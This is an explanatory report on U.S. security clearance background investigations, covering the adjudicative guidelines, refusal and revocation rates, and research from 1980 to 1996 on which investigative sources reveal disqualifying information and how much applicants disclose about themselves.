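# Which background investigation sources yield disqualifying information

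## What does a background investigation check, and what counts as disqualifying?

A background investigation is a government's inquiry into a person's past before it trusts them with secrets or a sensitive job. In the United States, it is the main step towards a security clearance, the finding that a person is eligible to see classified information at the Confidential, Secret or Top Secret level. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95 percent of federal investigations. It completed more than 2.6 million in fiscal 2025, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025), though that total includes investigations of people whose jobs involve no secrets.

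The shallowest investigations consist of record searches. In the deepest, an investigator also goes out to interview people who know the applicant, which takes far more time. Since the late 1970s, government researchers have reviewed thousands of closed case files to find out what each source contributes. To understand their results, a reader needs to know what the sources are and how little of what investigators find leads to the denial or loss of a clearance.

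### From questionnaire to decision

Suppose a defence contractor wants to hire an engineer for work that requires Top Secret access. She cannot apply for the clearance herself. *The Personnel Vetting Process* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues), a guide for applicants from the research organisation RAND, divides the process into as many as six steps, starting with a conditional job offer and a sponsor.

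The engineer then fills in a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, schooling, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests, and names people who know her well. She also gives her fingerprints. The sponsoring agency reads the form, runs initial database checks and may grant an interim clearance while the full investigation goes ahead.

For most of the period that the research covers, the full investigation for Top Secret access was the Single Scope Background Investigation, or SSBI; current standards keep some of its parts and have replaced others. An investigator sits down with the engineer for the subject interview, goes through her answers and asks about gaps and contradictions. The investigator also talks to other people:

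- listed references, the acquaintances whom she named on the form;
- developed references, acquaintances whom the investigator finds through other people and whom she did not choose;
- neighbours at her present and recent addresses;
- employers and colleagues, above all her supervisors;
- former spouses, if she has any.

The remaining sources are records. A credit report lists her loans, late payments and accounts in collection. The local agency check covers police, sheriff and court records in the places where she has lived, worked or studied. The national agency check covers federal files, including the FBI's name and fingerprint records. Schools confirm her degrees, a birth record confirms her identity and citizenship, and residence records such as a lease confirm where she has lived.

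A trained official called an adjudicator, not the investigator, reviews the file and decides whether to grant the clearance. An adjudicator who intends to refuse sends the applicant a statement of reasons. She can respond to it and can usually appeal. If the adjudicator approves her, she goes into continuous vetting, a system of automated checks on criminal, financial, travel and other records that now covers about 4.18 million people.

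### The thirteen guidelines

Adjudicators across the government use one public document, the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent, the role responsible for clearance policy. The guidelines sort every concern under thirteen headings: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities, and use of information technology.

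Each heading has a short explanation of why the subject matters, a list of conditions that "could raise a security concern and may be disqualifying", and a list of conditions that could mitigate the concern. For example, the engineer's credit report might show several accounts in collection. Inability to pay debts is on the first list. The second list includes a good-faith effort to repay, and debts caused largely by events beyond her control, such as a lost job, a divorce or a medical emergency, if she acted responsibly. If she fell ill, agreed to a repayment plan and has kept to it, the adjudicator can set the concern aside. The adjudicator would view the same debt very differently if it came from gambling losses she had hidden.

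This weighing is called the whole-person concept. The adjudicator considers favourable and unfavourable facts together, and asks how serious, recent and frequent the conduct was, how old the person was, whether she acted voluntarily and why, whether she has changed, whether someone could use the matter to pressure her, and whether the conduct is likely to happen again. Very little disqualifies a person automatically. *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) confirms that past drug use, an arrest, a bankruptcy or a second citizenship need not end an application, although current use of illegal drugs generally does.

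Adjudicators must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security, which means against the applicant. One serious problem can be enough for a refusal, and so can several problems that would each be too minor under their own heading. The guidelines also allow adjudicators to approve an applicant with a warning about future incidents or, in some cases, with conditions.

Refusing to answer an investigator's lawful questions truthfully will normally disqualify an applicant, and deliberately omitting a relevant fact from the questionnaire is itself a listed concern under personal conduct. Walsh and colleagues warn applicants that failing to disclose drug use can raise more serious concerns than the use itself. A source can therefore be valuable even if it reveals nothing serious. For example, a police record of a minor arrest may matter mainly because the applicant denied having one.

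### Adverse information, issues and refusals

People who argue about background checks often confuse adverse information, issues and disqualifying information. Adverse information is anything unfavourable that an investigation finds, even a traffic fine or an allegation that proves false. An issue is a fact or pattern in someone's background that bears on whether to trust them, so an adjudicator has to weigh it. Disqualifying information is what an adjudicator actually denies or revokes a clearance on. The guidelines blur the distinction between the last two because they say that conditions "may be disqualifying" even when adjudicators often find them mitigated. The engineer's unpaid medical bills are adverse information and an issue, but they are disqualifying only if she loses the clearance over them.

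The DCI Security Committee's *Personnel Security Survey* (1980) provides the best early measure of how often adverse information leads to a refusal. The committee, an interagency group under the Director of Central Intelligence, had ten agencies code cases that they decided between October 1978 and January 1979. Adverse information appeared in 1,261 of the 5,204 investigations sampled, or 24 percent. The agencies decided against the person in 254 cases, about 5 percent of the sample, so four out of five people with adverse information were still approved.

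The survey has no direct count of issues, but it allows a rough estimate. The committee identified six kinds of information that were minor or easy to verify without an investigation: non-citizen applicants, non-citizen spouses, foreign relatives who were unlikely to become hostages, drug experimentation, juvenile records and minor traffic violations. Excluding those leaves 849 cases, or 16 percent of the total. This estimate is imprecise because drug experimentation did sometimes count against people, but it still puts the middle category well above the number of refusals.

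The likelihood of refusal depended heavily on the type of finding. The coders could record up to four findings per case. The table shows how often some of the common or revealing findings appeared, and how often those cases ended in refusal.

| Finding, 1978-79 | Times cited | Share in cases that ended in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Adult misdemeanour | 109 | 2% |
| Minor traffic violations only | 115 | 4% |
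| Foreign relatives, unlikely hostages | 62 | 5% |
| Drug experimentation | 222 | 15% |
| Financial irresponsibility, refusal to pay debts | 95 | 23% |
| Excessive debt | 37 | 27% |
| Poor judgment | 122 | 39% |
| Adult felony | 22 | 41% |
| Current marijuana use | 48 | 71% |
| Homosexual conduct | 30 | 77% |
| Current abuse of other drugs | 16 | 88% |

In 108 of the 254 refusals the coders recorded more than one finding, so a debt that appears in a refused case may have contributed little to the decision. Several rows also rest on very few people. But the shares differ widely enough that these problems don't explain the differences away. This makes it a problem to rank sources by how much adverse information they produce, because a source that mostly yields traffic fines could score the same as one that mostly yields current drug use.

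What counts as disqualifying depends on the rules of the day as well as on the applicant, as the row on homosexual conduct shows. In 1979 it was among the findings most likely to accompany a refusal, but the present guidelines forbid any adverse inference from sexual orientation alone. A source that was good at finding disqualifying information under one set of rules may therefore be less good under the next.

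The leading grounds have changed too. Drugs and alcohol made up 30 percent of the findings in the refused cases of 1978-79, and finances 9 percent. By 2017, finances were the most common ground, at least among contractors. *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, Jones's July 2026 compilation of official figures for a job board, cites a Defense Security Service letter on 486 contractor denials, of which 378 cited finances, 102 personal conduct, 66 drugs and 63 criminal conduct. The two populations differ, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Loyalty made up only 0.4 percent of adverse findings in the earlier survey.

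### How often the government refuses

The 5 percent refusal rate from 1978-79 is an average across agencies with very different results. At the State Department, 24 percent of cases contained adverse information and none ended in refusal. The FBI's sample consisted entirely of applicants to be special agents. It found adverse information on 38 percent of them and turned down everyone in that group. Of the CIA's polygraph cases, 61 percent produced adverse information and 21 percent ended in refusal. The committee could not fully explain the spread, but suggested differences in standards, in applicants and possibly in investigative practice. It also counted as refusals people whom an agency declined to hire on general suitability grounds, whatever the agency decided about their clearance, so the 5 percent overstates clearance denials.

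Revoking a clearance is much rarer than denying one, and it affects people who have already passed at least one investigation. *Sources of Information and Issues Leading to Clearance Revocations* (Fischer and Morgan, 2002), a study from the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, reports that less than 0.1 percent of the cleared defence workforce had clearances revoked in fiscal 1998. Its figures imply roughly 2,000 people, about three-quarters of them enlisted personnel. This rate is per year, while a denial rate is per decision, so the two are not directly comparable. Even over a twenty-year career, though, 0.1 percent a year would add up to at most about 2 percent.

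More recent figures are hard to find. Congress requires an annual report on the share of investigations that end in denial or revocation, but Jones found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) blanked out the denial tables in its fiscal 2019 edition and has released no edition since April 2020. The last edition with named agencies covers fiscal 2015, when denial rates for initial cases were 8.5 percent at the CIA, 7.0 at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, 6.1 at the National Security Agency and 4.7 at the National Reconnaissance Office, against 0.1 percent at the FBI and the State Department and 0.0 at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Revocation rates ranged from 0.1 to 2.3 percent.

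The FBI's two denial rates, 38 percent and later 0.1 percent, measure different things. ODNI explained that the FBI and the State Department may drop an applicant at the suitability review, before the clearance decision, and that these cases do not count as clearance denials, although the 1980 survey did count them. An agency can therefore screen applicants very strictly and still report almost no clearance denials.

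The latest official count that Jones found for most of the defence workforce is for fiscal 2021, when the Defense Department's central adjudication office closed 836,461 cases and recorded 1,810 denials and revocations, or 0.22 percent. That percentage understates an applicant's chance of refusal, because many of the cases were not applications for clearances. The year before, according to DCSA's *FY20 Year in Review* (2021), the same office adjudicated 1,025,005 cases, of which only 109,042 were initial investigations at the Top Secret tier. The total also included 106,446 customer service requests, 42,409 incident reports and tens of thousands of low-level suitability cases.

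The number of denials and revocations also varies. ClearanceJobs (2021) reported figures that the Defense Department provided in response to a freedom-of-information request. They average about 5,657 denials and revocations a year for fiscal 2016 to 2019, three times the fiscal 2021 count. That would still be only about half of one percent of a caseload as large as fiscal 2020's.

These numbers are best read as approximate. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit for Congress, checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of fiscal 2024 and found 191, or 63 percent, inaccurate or incomplete. In one example Jones cites from the audit, an agency reported 839 Top Secret adjudications for contractors, but its own case records showed 142. The auditors did not choose the seven agencies as a representative sample, but together those agencies report on more than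 90 percent of all clearance holders.

The order of magnitude for refusals is probably still right, at well under 1 percent of the Defense Department's mixed caseload and several percent of initial applicants at some intelligence agencies. Psychological conditions, for example, rarely lead to refusal. Jones cites a DCSA fact sheet showing that 46,985 defence adjudications between 2012 and 2018 involved a psychological issue. Twelve of those ended in denial or revocation on that ground alone, and another 380 did so when there were other concerns too, for a combined rate of less than 1 percent.

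Such low rates make it hard to study which sources yield disqualifying information. At the fiscal 2021 rate, a random sample of 5,000 defence files would contain about eleven denials and revocations on average, far too few to compare a dozen sources. Researchers can deliberately select refused cases, as Fischer and Morgan did, or count issues in ordinary cases.

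## How do researchers measure what a source contributes?

Several sources often report the same issue, so researchers who count issues in ordinary cases have to decide how to divide the credit among them. Suppose the engineer applying for Top Secret access has defaulted on a car loan. She admits it on her questionnaire, her credit report lists it, and her supervisor remembers calls from a debt collector. The supervisor has given information about an issue, but the government would have known about the default without him.

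Four measures handle this overlap differently. In the formulas below, a check means investigators consulted one type of source in one case, and a citation means one source revealed one adverse finding.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Yield | Cases in which the source gave issue information ÷ cases in which investigators checked the source |
| Undisclosed yield | Cases in which the source gave issue information that the subject had not disclosed ÷ cases in which investigators checked the source |
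| Unique yield | Issues (or cases) that only this source revealed ÷ all issues (or cases) found |
| Productivity index | (The source's citations ÷ all citations) ÷ (the source's checks ÷ all checks) |

In the engineer's case, the supervisor and the credit report each add to the yield of their type of source, but not to its undisclosed or unique yield. If she had hidden the default, both would count as giving undisclosed information, but neither would be unique because either one alone would have revealed it. The supervisor's account would be unique only if the credit report had missed the default and nobody else had mentioned it.

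### Why undisclosed does not mean unique

*SSBI Source Yield* (Carney, 1996), a PERSEREC study, measured yield and undisclosed yield for each source in the full Top Secret investigation. The two can differ widely. Investigators interviewed neighbours in 983 of the study's cases, all of which contained at least one issue. Neighbours gave information about an issue in 100 of them, a yield of 10 percent. In 77 of those 100, the applicant had already mentioned it on the questionnaire or in the interview. Neighbours reported something the applicant had not disclosed in only the other 23, an undisclosed yield of 2.3 percent.

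The study also separates material information, which was enough to prove that an issue existed, from corroborative information, which confirmed an issue without first-hand evidence. Neighbours gave material information in about 2 percent of cases and corroborative information in about 8 percent, so most of their 10 percent yield confirmed something that the file already contained or that another source could prove.

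Carney did not count how many of the 23 undisclosed reports came from neighbours alone, so the number could be anywhere from none to all 23. Across all sources, the undisclosed reports add up to 369, but Carney reports 187 cases in which the applicant had not supplied the issue. That is about two reports per case, which suggests that sources often duplicated one another. The comparison is rough because reviewers picked out the 187 cases by the first issue listed, and some of the 369 reports may concern a second or third issue.

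Readers can easily confuse the two measures because the study at one point describes record checks that produced no undisclosed information as providing no "unique issue information". This is correct, since a source that only repeats what the applicant has said cannot be the sole source of anything. But a source that produces undisclosed information is not necessarily the only one to produce it, so the 2.3 percent for neighbours is only an upper limit on their unique yield.

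"Undisclosed" here means only that the applicant did not reveal the information on the form or in the ordinary interview. Reviewers re-examined 177 of the 187 cases and found 46 in which the material evidence on the first or second issue came from a CIA polygraph examination. Carney points out that the applicants in those cases did eventually supply the information.

The measure can also undervalue a source. If the engineer admits to social drinking and a neighbour describes finding her unconscious on the stairs, a reviewer might well record that she had disclosed the drinking. The neighbour's account would then add nothing to the undisclosed yield, even though an adjudicator would care much more about it than about the engineer's admission.

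Unique yield is the most relevant measure for budget cuts because it approximates what the government would lose by dropping one source and keeping the rest. It can mislead anyone who wants to drop two. If only a neighbour and a listed reference know about a drinking problem, each has a unique yield of zero for that case, but an agency that drops both will miss the problem.

A source's measured contribution also depends on which other sources it is compared with. In the DCI Security Committee's survey, the FBI fingerprint check turned up adverse information in 15 cases where the local police check had none. But only six findings came from the fingerprint check alone. The committee partly dealt with this by testing sources in groups, counting the findings that would have been lost without each group.

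### The productivity index

Yield has an obvious weakness when one source is in nearly every investigation and another in half of them: a raw count of findings favours the source that investigators use most. The DCI Security Committee devised the productivity index to correct for this. Its calculation for the subject interview went as follows:

- Interviewed applicants admitted 374 adverse findings, out of 2,803 citations for all sources. That is 13.34 percent of citations.
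- Agencies interviewed 2,646 applicants, out of 58,798 checks of all kinds. That is 4.50 percent of checks.
- Dividing 13.34 by 4.50 gives an index of 2.96.

The interview therefore produced about three times its share of the findings. The committee also calculated a version of the index for unique findings, which came from only one source. The interview produced 156 of these 773 findings, or 20.18 percent, which gives an index of 4.48. Its plain unique yield is 9 percent, or 156 of all 1,730 adverse findings.

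The index is easier to interpret if the formula is rearranged as a source's citations per check divided by the average for all sources. The subject interview produced 14.1 citations per 100 checks and the average was 4.8, so the ratio is again 2.96. Because the index is relative to the other sources on the list, the committee warned that readers should compare it only with others in the same table.

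A source's index depends on which other sources are on the list. A third of all the checks were searches of four sets of federal files, which the committee counted as part of almost every case and which rarely turned up anything. These searches lower the average and so raise every other source's index. Without the federal files, the interview's index would be about 2.5, even though the interviews would have found the same amount.

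Two other details affect what the 2.96 means. It is based on the number of findings rather than the number of cases, and one interview could produce up to four citations, so at most 14.1 percent of interviews revealed anything. Also, more than half of the 2,646 interviews were "administrative screenings" by people such as personnel officers and company commanders, and trained investigators conducted only 1,162.

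The third detail matters most because some of the 374 admissions may already have been on the questionnaire. The coding form had a single field for anything the applicant admitted before the investigation, on paper or face to face. If the agency had interviewed the applicant, the committee credited the interview, so readers cannot tell from the index what the interview added to the questionnaire.

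The committee's calculations mostly match its appendix. One clear exception is the index for Office of Personnel Management files in refused cases, which appears as 1.56, although the underlying percentages give 0.18. The 1.56 figure is the source's share of citations, apparently copied into the wrong column.

### How the 1980 survey collected its data

In the spring of 1977, the DCI Security Committee ran a pilot in which adjudicators coded 1,612 cases. When several sources revealed the same problem, the adjudicator circled one "key" source, the one that the least extensive investigation would have included. This method avoids double counting but relies on the adjudicator's judgment. The 1980 survey recorded every source instead.

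The pilot study favored surveying refusals alone. It estimated that each agency refused someone about once every four working days and that a form took at most ten minutes, so each agency could document all its refusals in about 15 minutes a week. The 1980 survey instead covered every kind of decision, which is why it contains so few refusals.

For each case, the adjudicator marked on a machine-readable card which types of source investigators had checked. The adjudicator also listed any adverse findings in order of gravity, recording each one's category, how far back an investigator had to look to find it, and every source that had revealed it. The committee then calculated a second set of indices using only the findings in refused cases, which partly separates serious findings from trivial ones.

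The ten agencies sampled cases differently. One submitted every fifth case because it had so many. Another submitted every case that came through, but these 155 cases were only 6 percent of the applicants it processed that fiscal year. About 41 percent of the people in the survey had been through an earlier check, which may have removed some of the worst risks.

Agencies also used different sources on different people, so an index can reflect the applicants as well as the source. The polygraph has by far the highest index in the table, 14.96, but all 327 polygraph cases came from the CIA. The table therefore compares CIA applicants who took a polygraph with applicants checked through other sources at ten agencies.

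The data from the cards also contained errors. Adjudicators mismarked some cards, machines misread others, and some people's year of birth was recorded as 1978 or 1979. The committee corrected what it could from the original files, but one of its corrections may have introduced a bias. When a card listed a source as having revealed something but not as having been checked, the committee added the missing check. It could not add forgotten checks that had revealed nothing, so sources look slightly more productive than they were, although nobody can tell by how much.

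### How PERSEREC's 1996 study worked

Carney had the narrower purpose of helping officials decide whether the Top Secret investigation could look back seven years instead of ten, and the yields of individual sources were part of the evidence. A 1995 executive order had required the officials to set common standards for background investigations.

Five experienced adjudicators from the CIA, the Defense Department, the National Reconnaissance Office and the Office of Personnel Management reviewed 1,101 files. They recorded up to three issues in each file, along with the sources that had given information about them. They worked as one team throughout, so their coding was probably more consistent than that of the many adjudicators who filled in cards for the 1980 survey.

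The team dropped 73 files because the main source of information was not a standard part of the investigation. That left 1,028 cases, 697 of them with a single issue. This exclusion makes sense for a study of the standard sources, but it means the results don't cover cases in which another source provided most of the information.

Everyone in the sample was at least 28, had never been investigated before, and had at least one issue. The age limit ensured that the full ten-year investigation applied, since ten years back from 28 is 18. But because of that limit, the results are weak evidence about applicants in their early twenties, who have shorter credit histories and fewer former employers and made up a large part of the 1980 survey.

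The sampling method varied by agency, from a convenience sample of the most recent cases to every case that qualified. Carney acknowledges that this rules out confidence intervals but argues that the sample is large enough to make the findings "fairly robust". A difference between a 30 percent yield and a 10 percent yield is unlikely to be due to chance in a sample that large, but the sample's size does not correct for agencies whose recent cases happened to be unusual.

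The team also measured seriousness in the 177 cases it re-examined. Reviewers rated each issue from 1 (very unlikely to lead to an adverse decision) to 5 (so severe that disapproval was likely to be automatic), then rated the information from each source on the same scale. These ratings are a better guide to a source's value than a count, but they cover only cases in which the applicant had not provided material information about the first issue.

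### What neither design can show

The 1996 yields do not measure how often a source finds something among all applicants, because every case in the sample had an issue. If one applicant in five has an issue, a 10 percent yield for neighbours becomes 2 percent of all investigations, and their undisclosed yield drops from one case in 43 to about one in 210. The 1980 survey included people with clean records. Its residence checks, which covered neighbours and housing records, produced 81 citations in 4,963 checks, or 1.6 percent. Most of the sixfold gap between the two studies' figures for neighbours comes from the choice of cases.

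The mix of issues also affects the results. Finances were the first issue listed in 28 percent of the 1996 cases but accounted for only 9 percent of the adverse findings in the earlier survey. Because there was more for credit reports to reveal in 1996, a higher score for them would not prove that the reports had improved.

Both studies can only compare sources with each other, so a problem that every source missed does not appear in their results. Drug use figures suggest that this happened often. The DCI Security Committee found drug experimentation in only 4 percent of its cases, while one agency had reported 46 percent drug involvement in a multi-year study of several thousand people. The committee suspected that some agencies' interviews were not thorough enough. It also could not count the people who never applied because they expected an investigation.

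Favourable information does not count towards any of the four measures. A university record that confirms the engineer's degree, or a former colleague who explains that her debts came from her mother's illness, may help an adjudicator approve her. The university record also helps to confirm her identity. The committee stressed that agencies need both kinds of evidence and that its survey had measured neither. A low index is therefore a weaker reason to drop a source that investigators use mainly to confirm facts.

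The index also leaves out cost, even though it is described as a ratio of results to effort. A computer search of fingerprint files and a day spent tracking down three neighbours each count as one check. The 1980 cards did not record how many people investigators spoke to. The committee noted that federal file searches had low indices but were cheap, which could make them better value than their rank suggests.

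The order in which investigators use sources may distort the results most of all. The applicant fills in the questionnaire first, so anything she admits there doesn't count as undisclosed when another source reports it. She may also admit more because she expects the investigator to talk to her neighbours, in which case the questionnaire's yield is partly due to the neighbour interviews. However, once an issue has come up, investigators ask later sources about it specifically, which raises the yield of those sources.

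The polygraph results in the 1980 survey have the same weakness. Examinations usually came after the rest of the investigation, and the DCI Security Committee described them as closer to a confrontation. The subject interviews counted in the survey all came beforehand. The committee had hoped to compare polygraphs given before and after an investigation, but the agency that gave most of its polygraphs first could not take part.

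### The 1989 and 1991 studies

Researchers can avoid having to divide credit among sources by comparing whole investigations. In *Issues Developed in Background Investigations Conducted by Defense Investigative Service*, Lewis, Carney and Koucheravy (1989) compared 881 ordinary Background Investigations with 812 of the more extensive Special Background Investigations, all from 1987 and 1988. They found little difference between the two in the type or amount of derogatory information. The abstract gives no figures for individual sources.

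That result is evidence against the value of the extra work in the longer investigation, but it isn't conclusive because people weren't assigned to the two types at random. If those who needed the longer investigation had cleaner records to begin with, the extra steps could have found a larger share of their problems and still produced similar totals.

The intelligence community also conducted its own evaluation, *Evaluation of DCID 1/14 Investigative Requirements* (1991), named after the directive that set investigative standards for access to especially sensitive intelligence. The evaluation does not appear to be public, but Carney cites one result from it, based on a study conducted in 1990, that the questionnaire was productive 57 percent of the time. This is close to the 60 percent in the 1996 sample, which is mildly reassuring about the later study's sampling, at least for the questionnaire.

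*An Analysis of Security Background Investigation Data with Relation to Subsequent Discharge* (Koucheravy, 1988), a thesis by one of the 1989 authors, analysed 564 files on Navy recruits. PERSEREC had selected the files by how each recruit's service ended, drawing 100 for each of five kinds of adverse discharge and 200 for normal completion, then removing those with cancelled investigations. Only about 0.18 percent of investigated recruits left after a court martial, so a random sample would have needed nearly 41,000 files to match the 73 such cases in the data.

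With this kind of sample, Koucheravy could compare the backgrounds of recruits who did well with those of recruits who did badly. But the raw totals could not show how often a source would turn up a problem among recruits in general, because PERSEREC had chosen a sample in which bad outcomes were far more common than in the Navy.

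## How much do applicants reveal about themselves?

Applicants supply most of what the government learns about their problems. Carney's team reviewed 1,028 cases that all contained an issue. The questionnaire gave issue information in 617 of them, or 60 percent, and the interview with an investigator did so in 436 of the 1,008 cases with a recorded result, or 43 percent. In about half of those 436 interviews, applicants only repeated what they had written on the questionnaire. The rest, equal to 21 percent of cases, brought out an issue that was not on the questionnaire. Together, the questionnaire and the interview revealed the issue in 81 percent of cases, and investigators learned of it elsewhere in the other 19 percent.

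The 81 percent figure somewhat overstates how much applicants disclose, because it counts only problems that somebody found. If the other sources caught only half of what applicants hid, the true share would be about 68 percent. Reviewers also appear to have judged disclosure by the first issue they listed in each file, which was not necessarily the most important one. Since 331 of the cases had two or three issues, an applicant who admitted an old debt but hid her drug use could count as having disclosed.

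Applicants revealed less in the 1978-79 cases. The DCI Security Committee had usable records of the applicant's response in 1,133 cases with adverse information, and the applicant admitted at least part of it in 709 (63 percent). One likely reason for the difference is that 43 percent of the people in the earlier survey only filled out paperwork, while by 1996 an interview with an experienced investigator was a standard part of the full investigation.

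### Why people volunteer damaging information

The obvious reason for applicants to be honest is that lying is risky. In *Guide to Completing the Vetting Questionnaire*, Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues warn applicants that false or missing information can lead to delays or denial. DoD's *Police Record Check*, a form for military recruits, warns that knowingly making a false statement may lead to a fine, imprisonment or both.

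Agencies often forgave false statements, at least in 1978-79. The DCI Security Committee's coders recorded 122 findings that an applicant had failed to cooperate, and 114 of these were falsifications. Only 26 of the 122 (21 percent) appeared in cases that ended in refusal, compared with 24 percent of all adverse findings. Many of the lies may have concerned small matters, though, and applicants had no way of knowing these refusal rates.

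People may also admit to problems because they expect the government to find out anyway. In first-time investigations, applicants admitted 34 of 35 findings about foreign connections. They also admitted 85 percent of the criminal matters that an agency had asked them about, but only 48 percent of the findings about dishonesty. The committee observed that applicants tended to lie about dishonest conduct especially when no record of it existed.

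That pattern fits the idea that people confess what a records search would reveal, but applicants may simply have found the offences in the criminal category easier to admit. The committee put theft and fraud under dishonesty, which left mostly traffic violations, misdemeanours and juvenile offences in the criminal category. Every applicant in the two studies faced both a penalty for lying and a set of checks, so the data cannot show how much each contributed.

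### An alarm or a complete record?

Carney's study also contains the main objection to relying on what applicants say. Of the 177 cases his reviewers re-examined, 45 ended with a denial or with the applicant resigning over security issues. The reviewers compared how serious the problem looked from the applicant's account with how serious it looked from other sources. The two matched in three of the 45 cases (6.7 percent). The other 42 applicants had all made the problem look less serious than it was.

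The team re-examined only files in which the applicant had given no material information about the first issue, so this figure is not an estimate of how often applicants in general play down their problems. Carney gives no matching figure for the much larger group who did disclose.

The 1978-79 survey allows a more balanced comparison because it covers refused applicants whether or not they had been open. Excluding the polygraph cases, these applicants had admitted 39 percent of the findings against them, at least in substantial part. They had falsified or withheld 30 percent, and nobody had asked them about another 30 percent. Admitting a problem in substantial part is easier than describing its full severity, but many refused applicants had still told the government about the problem.

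The objection matters more when self-report is treated as a complete record than when it is used to prompt further investigation. Suppose the engineer writes on her form that she has "missed a few car payments", when she stopped paying a year ago and the lender has repossessed the car. An investigator who reads her answer will still look at her credit report and ask the lender. But an adjudicator who read nothing else would mistake a serious default for a minor lapse.

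Carney draws the same distinction when he advises agencies to listen to the applicant but investigate with other sources. The DCI Security Committee's 1977 pilot led to a similar conclusion, that every investigation should include an interview but that the interview was not effective enough to replace fieldwork. Phased reinvestigations, in which investigators talk to references only after another source has raised an issue, rely partly on self-report to raise it. They can work even if applicants routinely understate their problems, as long as applicants mention them. They are weakest when an applicant says nothing or admits one problem to draw attention away from another.

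The information applicants volunteer also tends to be somewhat older than what they hide. A seven-year search would have captured the information 89 percent of the time when an employment interview confirmed something the applicant had disclosed, and 96 percent of the time when it revealed something undisclosed. Carney suggests that many admissions concern old, long-dormant problems. The gap is small, but it matters because the hidden information is more often recent, and recent conduct usually counts for more in the decision.

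### What applicants hid, and what nobody asked

The DCI Security Committee had adjudicators record how the applicant had handled each adverse finding. Applicants had admitted 800 of 1,687 findings (47 percent) and falsified information about 361 (21 percent). Nobody had asked them about another 385 (23 percent). The remaining 141 had no entry. Excluding those, applicants had admitted 52 percent, falsified information about 23 percent and not been asked about 25 percent.

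"Falsified" is a harsh label, because the coders were told to apply it even to information that the applicant had merely withheld. The count also includes some duplication, because a lie on the form was itself an adverse finding. In first-time investigations, 89 of the 269 falsified findings were listed under failure to cooperate, a heading that consisted almost entirely of falsification. Excluding that heading, applicants had been truthful about 73 percent of the findings that an agency had asked them about.

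Their answers varied a great deal with the way the agency had questioned them. The percentages below leave out the blank entries.

| How the agency questioned the applicant | Findings | Admitted | Falsified or withheld | Not asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written form only | 768 | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| Interview by a personnel officer, commander or similar | 300 | 66% | 11% | 23% |
| Interview by a trained investigator | 290 | 60% | 14% | 26% |
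| Polygraph examination | 188 | 90% | 7% | 3% |

Applicants admitted just under half of what the agency had asked about when they answered on paper, and more than 80 percent when they answered face to face. Agencies did not assign applicants to these methods at random, so the gap does not establish that people find it harder to lie to a person than to a form. One agency, with 346 cases, had an unusually high share of findings about lack of cooperation, dishonesty and irresponsibility, and differences of that kind could explain part of the gap.

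The trained investigators did no better than the personnel officers and commanders at getting truthful answers, which is a little surprising. They obtained slightly more admissions, about 15 per 100 applicants compared with 13. But they also skipped many subjects, and in the refused cases they had not asked about 40 of the 105 findings with a recorded response. The committee thought that agencies too often failed to ask, and recommended that even the professional interviews cover more subjects.

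The topics that agencies skipped were not the same as the topics that applicants concealed. This table covers people with no previous investigation.

| Topic | Findings | Admitted | Falsified or withheld | Not asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign connections | 35 | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Criminal matters other than theft and fraud | 185 | 74% | 13% | 14% |
| Drugs and alcohol | 254 | 68% | 18% | 14% |
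| Dishonesty, including theft and fraud | 85 | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| Sexual conduct | 46 | 37% | 15% | 48% |
| Medical and emotional problems | 39 | 33% | 8% | 59% |
| Irresponsibility | 150 | 26% | 37% | 37% |
| Finances | 82 | 24% | 10% | 66% |

Applicants appeared least forthcoming about money, partly because agencies had not asked about two-thirds of the financial problems they later found. When agencies did ask, applicants admitted 20 of 28 problems. The pattern was the same for health. On both topics, better questions would probably have helped more than more suspicious interviewers.

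By contrast, applicants often lied about dishonesty even when asked. Irresponsibility is harder to interpret because it included poor judgment and insubordination, and an applicant may sincerely disagree with a former boss who accuses her of either. An investigator would usually need to hear about such behavior from someone other than the applicant.

More intensive interviews might uncover more drug use. Two agencies in the survey ran intensive interview programmes, and one of them also used a polygraph. They recorded drug experimentation in 93 of 507 cases (18 percent) and 23 of 155 cases (15 percent), against the survey's average of 4 percent. Their applicants may have differed from those at other agencies, but the gap supports the committee's suspicion that other agencies' interviews were not thorough enough.

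### Clearer questions and computer interviewers

The current questionnaire covers money, health and drugs in detail, so agencies are less likely to leave out a whole subject. But it is so complex that honest people can get the answers wrong. Walsh and colleagues point out that some questions cover the past seven years, some the past ten and some a whole lifetime. Applicants must report marijuana use even where it was legal, and arrests even if a court has since sealed or expunged the record. They must also decide which foreigners count as "close and/or continuing" contacts.

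An omission on such a form may be a misunderstanding, so investigators who treat every omission as a lie will overestimate dishonesty. The form also limits disclosure by design. Walsh and colleagues tell applicants to leave out anything older than the period a question covers, because an agency may send the form back for correction if they include it. An applicant who leaves out an eight-year-old problem when the question covers seven years is therefore answering correctly.

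Another approach is to ask applicants repeatedly. In a 1999 report on military recruiting, GAO found that the services gave each applicant as many as 14 opportunities to disclose criminal offences, to as many as seven different officials. Repeated questions give forgetful or nervous recruits more chances to disclose an offence, but they also give recruits who are determined to lie more practice at it.

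The government's National Center for Credibility Assessment, which began as the Army's polygraph school (The Washington Times, 2014), has also tested replacing the human interviewer with an on-screen avatar that asks people about their backgrounds. According to Security Magazine's *Robots Could Run Security Screening Soon*, people were more likely to admit alcohol use and mental health problems to the avatar, but their answers about drugs and crime hardly changed. The volunteers were Army trainees in a mock interview (Engadget, *Government turns to robots for security interviews*, 2014). None of them stood to lose a clearance, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people behave when a job is at stake.

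Recent research on chatbots has the same weakness, and its results are mixed. In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025), 14 participants said they would find it easier to disclose some things to a chatbot, six preferred a human and 44 saw no great difference. *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment with 188 people, found that participants overshared in a chatbot interview on a sensitive topic. When they could edit their transcripts with help from an AI tool, they left in less identifying information.

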